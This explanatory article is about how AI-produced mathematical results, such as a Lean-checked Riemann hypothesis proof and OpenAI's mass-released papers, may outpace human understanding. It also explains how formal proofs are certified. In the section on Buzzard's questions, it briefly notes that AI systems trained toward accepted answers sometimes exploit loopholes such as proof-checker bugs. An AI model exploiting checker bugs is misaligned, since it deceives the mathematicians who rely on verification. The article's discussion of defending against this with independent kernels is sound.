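# Loss of human understanding when AI systems make scientific discoveries

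## What it means to understand a scientific result

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce mathematical proofs, predictions about molecules, designs for instruments and experimental findings that researchers can check, and often use, before anyone can explain them. "Loss of human understanding" refers to a possible outcome in which science has more and more correct results but fewer people who can say why those results hold, notice when one fails, or extend the work on their own. In a November 2026 radio news story, *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, Brumfiel (2026) reported that AI had verified a century-old mathematical hypothesis and asked whether anyone would ever understand it.

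### Knowing that a result is true and understanding why

A person can know that a result is true because someone reliable said so, but being told is not enough to understand it. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026), an essay on the future of mathematicians, illustrates the difference with Fermat's Last Theorem. The existing proof relies on modularity, a body of ideas that now organises much of number theory. If a machine had instead printed a valid but conceptually opaque proof in 1990, number theorists would have known that Fermat was right but would still have lacked the ideas that make the existing proof valuable. *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) recounts a more general point that the philosopher Yehuda Rav made in 1999, that proofs contain methods, constructions and links to other problems, and the theorem is only their public summary.

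Some philosophers hold that science as a whole aims at understanding. Finnur Dellsén argues that science progresses when scientists come to grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world, whereas an influential older view holds that it progresses by accumulating knowledge. Henk de Regt ties understanding to scientists' skills. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, draw on Dellsén and de Regt to conclude that an archive of correct AI findings that no one can explain would not achieve the aim of understanding. Dellsén's inclusion of prediction leaves some room for dispute, since a researcher with an accurate model can predict a great deal. But on his account scientists must themselves grasp how to make the predictions, and running a model does not give them that grasp.

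Understanding is hard to observe, so it helps to have tests. Heidari and Mohseni divide it into three abilities. People who understand a result can explain it, including its assumptions and limits. They can challenge it and reject it if it is wrong. They can also maintain the skills behind it, which means reproducing the argument without AI and extending its methods to new problems. Heidari and Mohseni expect that people will often still be able to explain what AI systems find, and that heavy reliance on AI will weaken the other two abilities first.

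Scientific understanding belongs to a community more than to any one member. Few physicists can derive everything their instruments depend on, but nobody considers this a problem for physics, because someone else in the field can derive the rest and colleagues can question that person. The loss discussed here occurs when no human has the missing understanding.

A *verified finding* is one whose correctness researchers have checked by methods their field accepts, such as replication or formal proof. An *understood finding* is a verified finding that members of the field can also explain, defend and contest. Heidari and Mohseni want researchers to state in their papers which kind they are reporting. A finding can be verified long before it is understood. For example, doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works. Verification also has limits.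 A replication shows only that an effect is robust, and a formal proof shows only that a formally worded statement follows, provided that the wording is right and the checking software is sound.

*Knowledge Collapse*, a 2026 Boston Review essay by the number theorist Harris, surveys recent work by philosophers of mathematics and finds that no two of them agree on what understanding is. Some say that understanding a proof means rationally reconstructing its underlying plan. Others identify understanding with the abilities that let someone reason successfully. Another account treats it as a relation between a person and a part of mathematics. This relation typically involves unification, abstraction, visualisation and mechanisms, but can't be reduced to any of them. If understanding is just the ability to reason successfully, a machine might have it, but perhaps not if understanding requires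 more. The three tests above lean towards the ability view, and they are useful mainly because people can apply them without settling the dispute. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) contributes to that dispute, but starts from the common ground that mathematicians want understanding as well as true statements.

### Three kinds of opacity

A result, process or model is opaque when people cannot follow its relevant steps. The philosopher Paul Humphreys wrote about "epistemic opacity" in computational science, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) applies the term to trained neural networks, in which nobody can survey all the factors that affect the output. Any one of the three can be opaque while the other two are clear, so people may be able to explain a result even if nobody knows how the model that produced it works.

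People can know how a result was produced and still find it hard to explain why it is true. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a conventional computer program to prove the four-colour theorem, which concerns the colouring of maps. They knew exactly what the program did and could in principle have said which case it was testing at any moment. But the full record of its work was far too long for anyone to read, and it contained no short explanation of why the theorem holds.

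Conversely, a search that nobody followed can produce a result that is easy to check. A cap set is a collection of points, each written as a string of *n* digits from 0 to 2, in which no three distinct points add up to zero (digit by digit, ignoring multiples of three). In 2023 Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues had a language model write short programs for building such sets. A scoring function rated each program, the better ones went back to the model as examples, and the loop eventually produced a cap set of 512 points for *n* = 8, where the previous record was 496. No one can retrace how the model came to write those programs. But any two points determine the only third point that would bring their sum to zero, so a checker need only go through 130,816 pairs and confirm that this third point is never in the set. The cap set example involves an opaque model as well as an opaque process,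 but the model isn't essential. Duede and Davey discuss the philosopher Tyler Burge's case of a mathematical genius whose explanations no one can follow. If such a person had written down the same 512 points, we could check them in the same way, even though we couldn't follow how the person found them.

Finally, people can understand both the research and its outcome without understanding the model. Alex Davies and colleagues reported in 2021 that a neural network had led mathematicians to a connection between algebraic and geometric properties of knots. The mathematicians formulated the theorem and proved it themselves, and the proof does not depend on what went on inside the network. Duede and Davey point out that people do understand how such models are trained, and that students in a first course on machine learning write their own versions of the training procedure, but people cannot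 interpret the many numerical weights that training produces.

### Predictive tools and AI scientists

How much understanding a field stands to lose depends on how much of its work it hands over to AI. A narrow predictive tool performs one step, turning a fixed kind of input into a fixed kind of output. For example, a neural network might sort graphs by whether four colours are enough to colour them. People choose the question, supply the inputs and interpret the answer, so if the answer baffles them, they still understand the rest of the argument. An AI scientist is a system of AI agents (programs that plan and act over many steps) that carries out several stages of research, from hypothesis to report, with little human direction. Heidari and Mohseni see this as the break with earlier automation. Instruments and statistical software took over particular steps but left people to judge the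 results, and the understanding each step required usually passed to someone else, such as a specialist, toolmaker or teacher. AI can now perform the whole cycle, including the checking and criticism through which people would otherwise catch its errors, and the understanding it displaces may not pass to anyone.

### The four-colour theorem as a precedent

Mathematicians faced a mild form of this problem fifty years ago. The four-colour theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Francis Guthrie noticed the pattern in 1852 while colouring the counties of England. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and it was accepted for 11 years until Percy Heawood found a flaw.

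Kempe's strategy survived the flaw, and every later proof follows it. Replace each region by a point and join two points when their regions share a border. Now suppose that some map needs a fifth colour, and take the smallest such map. The aim is to find a list of small patterns, called configurations, with two properties. The list must be *unavoidable*: any smallest counterexample has to contain at least one configuration from it. And each configuration must be *reducible*, which means that it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample, because one could remove or shrink it, colour what is left with four colours, and carry a colouring back to the original. If both hold, no counterexample exists. Kempe's own list was short, and his argument failed for a single entry, a point with five neighbours. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) describes what it took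 to repair this: Appel and Haken needed 1,936 configurations, which they later cut to 1,482. (Duede and Davey give 1,834; the list evidently shrank in stages.)

For each configuration, the program had to consider every colouring of the surrounding ring of points that could arise, and show that it either extends inwards or can be made to by swapping pairs of colours along chains. Colouring one of these small graphs is easy, but the number of cases to check grows quickly with the size of the ring. Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, puts it at about 20 million for a ring of 14 points. The checking took some 1,200 hours of computer time. People had chosen the list of configurations and argued by hand, using more than 300 rules, that it was unavoidable.

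The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem changed what a proof was. As Duede and Davey reconstruct his argument, belief in the theorem now rested on the premise that carefully written programs reliably output true claims. That premise is about a piece of equipment, and only experience can support it. Mathematicians therefore knew the theorem empirically, much as one knows a temperature from a thermometer. Burge replied in 1998 by comparing the program to memory. A mathematician who uses a lemma proved that morning relies on memory, but the resulting theorem rests on the remembered reasoning, not on the premise "my memory is reliable." Appel and Haken's program likewise carried out their own reasoning, only faster, on what *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) describes as a finite class of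 cases explicitly identified earlier in the proof.

Duede and Davey agree with Burge and extend his argument. They claim that even if an opaque AI system wrote a proof too long for any human to read, people could know the theorem on purely rational grounds by running a proof checker whose every step they understood. This seems right about knowledge, but people could come to know many theorems this way without being able to explain any of them.

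In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston wrote that he thought the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had little to do with doubts about the theorem or the proof, and instead reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". He compared it to people new to computers printing out the first 10,000 primes, then finding they had no use for the list because what they wanted was understanding. The British mathematician Frank Bonsall, whom Harris quotes in Boston Review, had similarly complained that personal understanding is impossible when part of the argument is "hidden away in a box".

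Thurston dismissed the doubts a little too quickly. In *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1997), Robertson, Sanders and colleagues reported that the 1976 proof had never been fully accepted, for two reasons. Nobody could verify the computer's part by hand, and the part meant for human readers was so complicated and tedious that, as far as they knew, no one had independently checked all of it. The second reason disturbed them more. They tried to read the 1976 proof, soon gave up, and spent a year building their own on the same plan, with 633 configurations and 32 rules. Mathematicians accepted that one at once. In 2005 Gonthier finished a version of the entire argument in Coq, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language).

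The complaint persisted after the question of correctness was settled. Robin Thomas, who helped produce the 1997 proof, had already called the theorem "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*. In 2026 Carsten Thomassen, a co-author of the newest proof, told Quanta Magazine that he still wanted a proof without a computer and would never stop thinking about it. This is good evidence that Thurston had identified a separate desire for understanding, even if he underrated the desire for correctness.

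Simpler and better-checked versions helped mathematicians accept the proof of the four color theorem, even though no one could read it through. Heidari and Mohseni stress that it also helped that people had designed the overall strategy and could understand both it and the program. A blog post, *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), says that Haken could almost always see at a glance whether a small graph was reducible, long before the computer had decided, and could easily find a substitute if one failed. Some of the acceptance was resignation. *Coloring graphs using topology* (2014) quotes Paul Erdős, who would have been happier without the computer, as remarking that "beggars cannot be choosers". When an AI system produces a proof, there may be no one with Haken's intuition for the problem and no strategy that a person understood beforehand.

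The theorem now meets the three tests fairly well. Graph theorists can explain the proof's strategy, have challenged and rebuilt the proof, and keep extending it. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest proof so far, with 8,202 configurations. But it shows that one can simplify a map in many places at once, which cuts the work of colouring *n* regions from about *n*² steps to about *n* log *n*. Some of the team are now trying the techniques on graphs drawn on other surfaces, such as a doughnut. Mathematicians have thus learned more from this proof than from a shorter one. They still lack a simple reason why four colours suffice, and there may not be one. Ian Stewart, also quoted in *Coloring graphs using topology*, thought it probably naive to expect an intellectually satisfying proof of every provable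 theorem.

### Ted Chiang's story of science without human scientists

In "Catching crumbs from the table", a one-page story for the journal *Nature*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined a whole science that ordinary humans struggle to understand. Its superior researchers are "metahumans", people whose parents chose a gene therapy for them before birth, though readers now will readily see their resemblance to machines. The narrator, a journal editor, notes that no one has submitted original research for 25 years. Metahumans share their findings directly from brain to brain, and the journals print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant ordinary humans.

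Some human scientists have quit. The rest practise what the editor calls hermeneutics, interpreting the work of others. They decipher metahuman publications, take metahuman devices apart to learn the physics behind them, and observe metahuman laboratories from a distance. The editor defends this as real science that adds to human knowledge, and argues that people may spot uses that metahumans overlook, such as a treatment to raise adult minds to the metahuman level. Experiments have confirmed one decipherment, of papers a decade old. But the interpreters can do less unaided. To study a new metahuman particle collider under the Gobi Desert, they rely on a portable neutrino detector that metahumans also built, and no human knows how it works.

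## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, have no divisors except 1 and themselves. They become rarer among larger numbers, and no one can predict the next prime from the ones before it, but mathematicians have a good estimate of how many there are up to any given size. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) explains the hypothesis as the claim that the primes never stray too far from this expected pattern. More precisely, the error in the estimate up to a number *x* should grow hardly faster than √*x*. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is off by about 38,000, which is well below the square root of a trillion, one million.

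Bernhard Riemann put the claim in a different form in 1859, using what mathematicians call the zeta function. For a number *s* greater than 1, it is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1/1^*s* + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Leonhard Euler had noticed that multiplying together one factor for each prime gives the same total. As Dunn Lab's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026) explains, this works because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. The function therefore carries information about the primes even though they don't appear in its definition. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which can be pictured as points on a plane, and asked where it equals zero. Its zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find. He conjectured that all the others lie on the vertical line where the horizontal coordinate (the "real part") is 1/2. Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the error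 in the prime count, and the further right a zero lies, the faster its wave grows. If they all lie on the line, no wave grows faster than √*x*.

The generalised Riemann hypothesis is the same claim about Dirichlet *L*-functions. These multiply the terms of the sum by a repeating pattern of values, which lets mathematicians count only the primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number, such as those ending in 7.

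Mathematicians had long assumed the hypothesis was true, and Yates notes that they had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". They hoped a proof would also explain something. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who had said in March that people prized such problems partly because solving them seemed to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

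### A proof without a paper

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved both hypotheses. He published a four-page note and an archive of code for the proof assistant Lean, but no paper. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that the archive has 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines. Mathlib, the shared library that Lean users build on, has 2.5 million lines written by more than 700 contributors, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). The proof was about seven times as long as the library it drew on.

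Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and that he knew little about one of its main subjects, automorphic forms on higher-rank groups. Claude had compiled the note's timeline, which begins on 6 October, and Alpöge warned that some entries paraphrased a summary by Claude and might make no sense. He said the starting point was his, because he had seen two ideas work together in a simpler setting and had steered the project towards the corresponding situation for whole numbers. By his account, Claude was far ahead of him near the end. He specifically credited Claude with choosing the length of a chain of constructions, and the square root in the theorem comes from that choice.

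He could have had the argument written out in prose, but thought it wrong to post an enormous document that no one could read. In a footnote he said that he had amused himself by producing such a document, more than 250,000 pages long. Many people took the number seriously. On 23 November he wrote on X that it was a joke and apologised for the confusion. Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in the French magazine Numerama, adds that he said his code was full of rubbish, though it compiled, and that he cited Tao's advice not to make jokes in scientific papers.

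### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a proof as an object that a program can inspect. A proof that A implies B is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. A proof that every whole number has some property is also a function, which takes a number and returns a proof that the number has that property. Longer proofs combine such functions. Lean checks a proof with its *kernel*, a small program that confirms that every function receives the kind of input it accepts and that the final result is a proof of the stated theorem. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person, a search procedure or a language model wrote the proof.

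An author who cannot yet prove a step can write "sorry" in its place and carry on. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* points out that Lean stores this placeholder as part of the proof. Anyone who asks Lean to list a theorem's assumptions will therefore find the gap.

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who does mathematics as an outsider, describes writing a sixty-page argument that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers, and later finding a gap in it. A journal's reviewer declined to look for the mistake and suggested Lean instead. Fukui formalised large parts of the argument, with AI agents doing most of the typing, until one step forced Fukui to state a claim that the manuscript had skipped. The manuscript had shown that certain polynomials were not squares, but the argument depended on their never taking square values, which does not follow. For example, *t*² + 1 is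 not the square of a polynomial, but at *t* = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. Lean did not point to the error, but it required Fukui to write down every assumption, and Fukui then saw that one of them had no proof.

This kind of checking used to take years. In 1998 Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. As Fukui recounts, the journal's referees eventually said they were only 99% certain, because they could not check all the computations. Hales then launched a project to formalise the proof, which took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

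### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, set out four questions to ask of any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. The answers explain how people could certify the Riemann hypothesis within a day without reading the proof.

Buzzard first asks whether the Lean statement matches the statement in ordinary mathematics. He gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept this as a statement, though nobody could prove it. A statement that was true but didn't match the intended theorem would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it. Some statements are also very hard to read. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups,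 which the company Axiom Math proved in October, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had met no one who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

Even short statements need a human reader. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, written by AI agents, applied Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files that the site had published. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 sentences on the site overstated what the files proved.

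For the Riemann hypothesis, people had done this work in advance. Mathlib has contained a definition for years, and experts had looked for traps in it, one of which Fukui recounts. The zeta function has no value at *s* = 1, where the sum grows without limit, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early version of the statement depended on the arbitrary value assigned there. If that value had been zero, the formal statement would have been false merely because 1 is not on the critical line. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current definition excludes the point.

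After the release, Andrew Sutherland of MIT added a further safeguard by connecting the theorem to formalised results by Guy Robin and Jeffrey Lagarias, which restate the hypothesis as inequalities about ordinary arithmetic. In Lagarias's version, the divisors of *n* never add up to more than *H* + e^*H* log *H*, where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. A reader who distrusts the definition of the zeta function can look at this inequality instead.

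Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles, which is hard to check for very large archives. His own computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the Riemann archive and obtained the same exported proof file.

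The code must also prove the theorem as stated. A large archive could contain a theorem with the right name that rests on a changed definition or an extra assumption. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the Riemann hypothesis. They then used a program called Comparator. According to its page on Reservoir, the user supplies the submitted solution, a list of permitted axioms, and a "challenge" file that states the theorem with the proof left blank. Comparator and another tool both confirmed that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's statement. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a record of checks run at the University of Waterloo, reports that the archive's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, these allow one to treat statements that imply each other as equal, to treat equivalent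 objects as equal after grouping them together, and to choose an element from any collection that has one.

Buzzard's last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. Lean had recently had a bug that could have let a false proof through, and AI systems sometimes find loopholes when they are trained to produce accepted answers. The remedy is to check the proof with other kernels. Rubinstein ran an independently written one called nanoda, and it accepted all 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. The Lean and Mathlib communities used several more, in different programming languages. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided set theory is consistent. All of them worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the archive could not interfere.

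On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof. J. L. Nielsen had already objected in a manuscript dated the day of the release, arguing that the proof was invalid because some definitions in the archive are "vacuously true", meaning that everything satisfies them. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) examines the objection through an independent build and an audit of the proof's dependencies. Nielsen's conclusion does not follow. If everything satisfies a definition, knowing that an object satisfies it gives no information, and a later step that needed information would fail the kernel's check. Such a definition can mislead a human reader, but it cannot help anyone prove a false theorem unless the theorem's own statement uses it, and here the statement came from Mathlib.

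Accepting the proof requires only three assumptions. The definition in Mathlib must mean what number theorists think it means, the kernels must not all share a bug that this proof triggers, and the foundations must be consistent. Hales cites a 1997 result that anything proved in a system like Lean's can be translated into standard set theory, if one also assumes that certain very large infinite sets exist. Mathematicians already accept most of this whenever they believe an ordinary theorem. The Riemann hypothesis has been verified on firmer evidence than most published mathematics, and none of that evidence required anyone to know why it is true.

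### The argument in outline

Alpöge started from a proof for a simpler, related problem. Mathematicians often replace whole numbers with polynomials over a finite number system, where a version of the Riemann hypothesis was proved decades ago. Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to prove it for curves. To show that a curve has few points, one builds a polynomial that is zero *m* times over at each of them, in the sense that (*t* − 1)³ is zero three times over at *t* = 1. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats. If the curve has *N* points, then *mN* ≤ *D*, so *N* ≤ *D*/*m*, and a larger *m* gives a better bound for a given *D*.

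This is hard to copy for whole numbers, because the test for a repeated zero of a polynomial uses derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a number such as 12. The new proof uses *theta lifts* instead. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another defined on a different space. Alpöge and Claude chained many of these lifts together, with each one taking the place of one more repeated zero. Alpöge credited Claude with the choice to make the chain about √*x* lifts long when studying primes up to *x*.

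*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the proof into three stages, described here in reverse order. The last stage uses a symmetry. A zero to the left of the critical line would have a mirror image to the right, so it is enough to rule out zeros on the right. The middle stage uses analysis to show that a zero on the right would make the error in the prime count swing both above and below its expected size by more than the hypothesis allows, so it is enough to show that the error never swings too far *upwards*. The first stage has to prove that one-sided bound, which is where nearly all the difficulty lies.

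The fullest account of how the bound arises is Liu (2026), *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Baiying Liu takes a large family of automorphic forms, applies the chain of lifts, and measures the result with a determinant, a number that gives the volume a set of vectors spans. Liu then estimates the logarithm of this determinant from both sides. Leaving out a small mismatch between two dimensions, which works in the proof's favour, the estimates per dimension are

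*A* − 3*L* − 2*I* ≤ log of the determinant ≤ *A* − *mR* + *L*.

Here *A* is a large normalising term, *L* and *I* are error terms, *m* is the length of the chain, and *R* is the error in the prime count multiplied by a known factor. The upper estimate contains *R* because of how Liu chose the family. The lower one relies on a principle familiar from many proofs in number theory: a whole number other than zero has size at least 1, so a determinant built from whole numbers cannot be too close to zero. When one compares the two sides, *A* cancels and leaves

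*mR* ≤ 4*L* + 2*I*.

This inequality has the same form as Stepanov's *mN* ≤ *D*. Because *m* is about √*x*, dividing by it reduces the prime error by that factor, to the size the hypothesis requires. With a much shorter chain, the same inequality would give a weaker theorem.

The plan fits on a page, but the paper in which Liu carries it out runs to about 700. The final stage of analysis and symmetry takes up seven pages. The lower estimate needs about 230, after another hundred on Galois representations, which record the symmetries of solutions to equations. A reader who knows only the outline can see why √*x* appears, but not why the lower estimate holds.

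### The first explanations

Rubinstein posted a guide to the proof on 21 November and a longer version, of 265 pages, the next day. He wrote it with Claude and two other AI systems, Codex and Gemini. It covers only the original Riemann hypothesis, in the style of classical number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates, and proves the estimates. Rubinstein reduces the main inequality, which is the hard part, to thirteen numbered hypotheses. He proves none of them outright and relies on the Lean code for some of what is missing. A reader could learn from the guide how the proof ends and which earlier claims to take on trust.

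On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, released a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems. Fukui puts the compact edition at 112,827 lines, of which about 76,000 are code, or roughly one line for every 150 in the original. Another edition, meant for reading, has about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein's check of the compact edition finished the next day, and all six kernels accepted it. The rapid shrinking suggests that much of the original length came from the way Claude had written the proof rather than from the mathematics. Alpöge had written that he thought short arguments would follow fairly quickly.

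Liu's paper followed at the end of the month. It keeps Sernau's arrangement but proves its claims from the published literature, without relying on the Lean code. Liu says that Codex and Claude helped with drafting, checking references, reasoning and auditing, and thanks Kaiwen Jin for pointing out an error. Finding an error requires understanding at least the passage that contains it. A prose account can contain mistakes that the Lean proof cannot, and although a mistake in Liu's paper would not affect the theorem, it could mislead anyone who learns the proof there.

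| Account | Date (2026) | Length | What it leaves unproved | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's note | 20 November | 4 pages | Nearly everything, which it leaves to the Lean archive | Claude compiled the timeline |
| Rubinstein's guide | 22 November | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses behind the main inequality | Claude, Codex and Gemini helped write it |
| Sernau's shorter proof | 25 November | About 76,000 or 300,000 lines of Lean | Nothing, but it is still code | Claude helped rewrite the original |
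| Liu's paper | End of November | About 700 pages | Nothing, by Liu's account | Codex and Claude helped with drafting and reasoning |

AI systems contributed to every one of these and to much of the material for beginners. Casey Dunn, a biologist at Yale, had Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 make the interactive introduction to the zeta function that Dunn Lab published. Fukui also mentions a unit-by-unit reading of Sernau's compact proof that AI agents produced and no human had yet refereed.

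Other efforts depend more on people. Three days after the certification, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration whose goals included a human-readable proof. When the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk at Cambridge on 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

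By early December, many mathematicians could explain what the theorem says, why the checks are convincing, and how the result follows from a one-sided bound on the primes. A smaller group, including Liu, Rubinstein and Alpöge, had set out some or all of the strategy behind that bound. A complete text of the long arithmetic in the middle of the proof existed under Liu's name, but no published account shows that any one person could take a colleague through that part without help from an AI system.

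### Permanent loss or delay

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede take the most pessimistic view. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. They note that mathematicians' own proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, and rely on what the community already knows. In their view, a flawless check does not make up for the absence of insight, and AI has not really proved the hypothesis. This is consistent with Duede's earlier claim, made with Davey, that people can *know* a theorem through a proof checker they understand. Duede can accept that we know the Riemann hypothesis is true and still deny that we have the shared understanding and insight a proof should provide.

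Most mathematicians now call the archive a proof, though whether to do so is partly a matter of words. The claim about insight is more substantial. It was accurate on 20 November, when even Alpöge could not have explained the whole argument. But De Toffoli and Duede's complaint would amount to a permanent loss only if the proof stayed unintelligible. Within ten days, Sernau had cut the code to less than a hundredth of its length and Liu had written the argument out in prose. Fukui calls the gap between certifying a theorem and explaining it "understanding debt", a term that implies people can close the gap.

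The results are more mixed on Heidari and Mohseni's three tests, which are whether people can explain a result, challenge it, and extend it without AI. People have made the most progress on explaining the proof. They have also begun to challenge it, by attacking the proof and correcting an account of it. Nobody can overturn a theorem that six kernels accept, so the useful criticism will be about the explanations.

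On 29 November, Liu and Axiom Math separately released proofs of a further generalisation, the extended Riemann hypothesis, for two broad classes of number systems. Liu notes that both proofs used the same determinant strategy but took quite different routes. Methods that no one understands do not usually spread to new problems in nine days, but this is evidence of human understanding only if people extended the ideas. Axiom Math builds AI systems to do mathematics, and Liu had already relied on AI for some of the reasoning in the earlier proof, so the ideas may have passed mainly from one AI system to another. Fukui thinks that even an excellent exposition by an AI would not be enough unless people could use the ideas.

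A better test would be whether number theorists can teach the lower estimate at a blackboard, answer questions about it, and adapt it to a problem that no AI system has tried. Two weeks is far too short to learn any proof of this size that well. Four days after the announcement, Williams expected mathematicians to spend months studying the proof, and thought it too early to say whether it contained ideas they could use elsewhere. People needed several years to absorb Grigori Perelman's human-written proof of the Poincaré conjecture, posted in 2002 and 2003. A second route to the Riemann hypothesis may also appear. Alessandro Maria Masullo has been working without AI on a draft proof of more than 900 pages, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Masullo himself says it is far from ready and has problems.

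The evidence so far suggests that human understanding of the proof is delayed rather than lost. People can state the proof's plan, it rests on established parts of number theory, and it is getting shorter. I expect specialists to understand it within a few years, though probably with AI as a tutor.

The Riemann hypothesis is also an unusually favourable case. Fukui observes that the profession gives little credit for a guide to someone else's theorem, and doubts whether dozens of people would have run the checks overnight for an unknown author. Fame made up for these weak incentives here. A less famous theorem with an equally long machine proof could pass the same checks and remain unexplained indefinitely because nobody was willing to write a guide to it.

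## OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematical results

On 6 October 2026, six weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, OpenAI published 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems in a public repository. This was far more problems than mathematicians could study at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

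### What OpenAI published

An unreleased OpenAI model produced the results, most of them from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, so the model succeeded on about one in eleven. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which people can often check directly. Most of the others are general proofs, which someone has to read or formalise.

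The best-known result is a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, about the same zeros of the zeta function. The 199-page paper proves that none of them has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. Before that, no one could exclude zeros from any strip of fixed width. The new result implies that the error in the estimated number of primes up to *x* is at most about *x*^(7/8). This bound is loose. When *x* is a trillion, it is about 32 billion, while √*x* is only a million. But the number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, said no one had imagined proving such a result without also proving the full hypothesis.

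The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University on one of the proofs: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal." Proofs and Prompts, a website run by mathematicians, collected signed reactions over the next few days. In its *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Xiaolei Wu recalls opening the group theory section and finding almost all the major open problems in the field.

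### The Navier–Stokes proof

A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a more famous result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how the velocity and pressure of a fluid change over time. Viscosity smooths out differences in velocity, but the fluid's own motion can concentrate them into ever smaller regions. For about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. The theorem applies only to the equations. Real water consists of molecules, so the equations would stop describing it well before anything became infinite.

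This proof took far more effort than a typical October result. *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and that formal verification took another 17. The cost was in the millions of dollars, according to *Scientific American*, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

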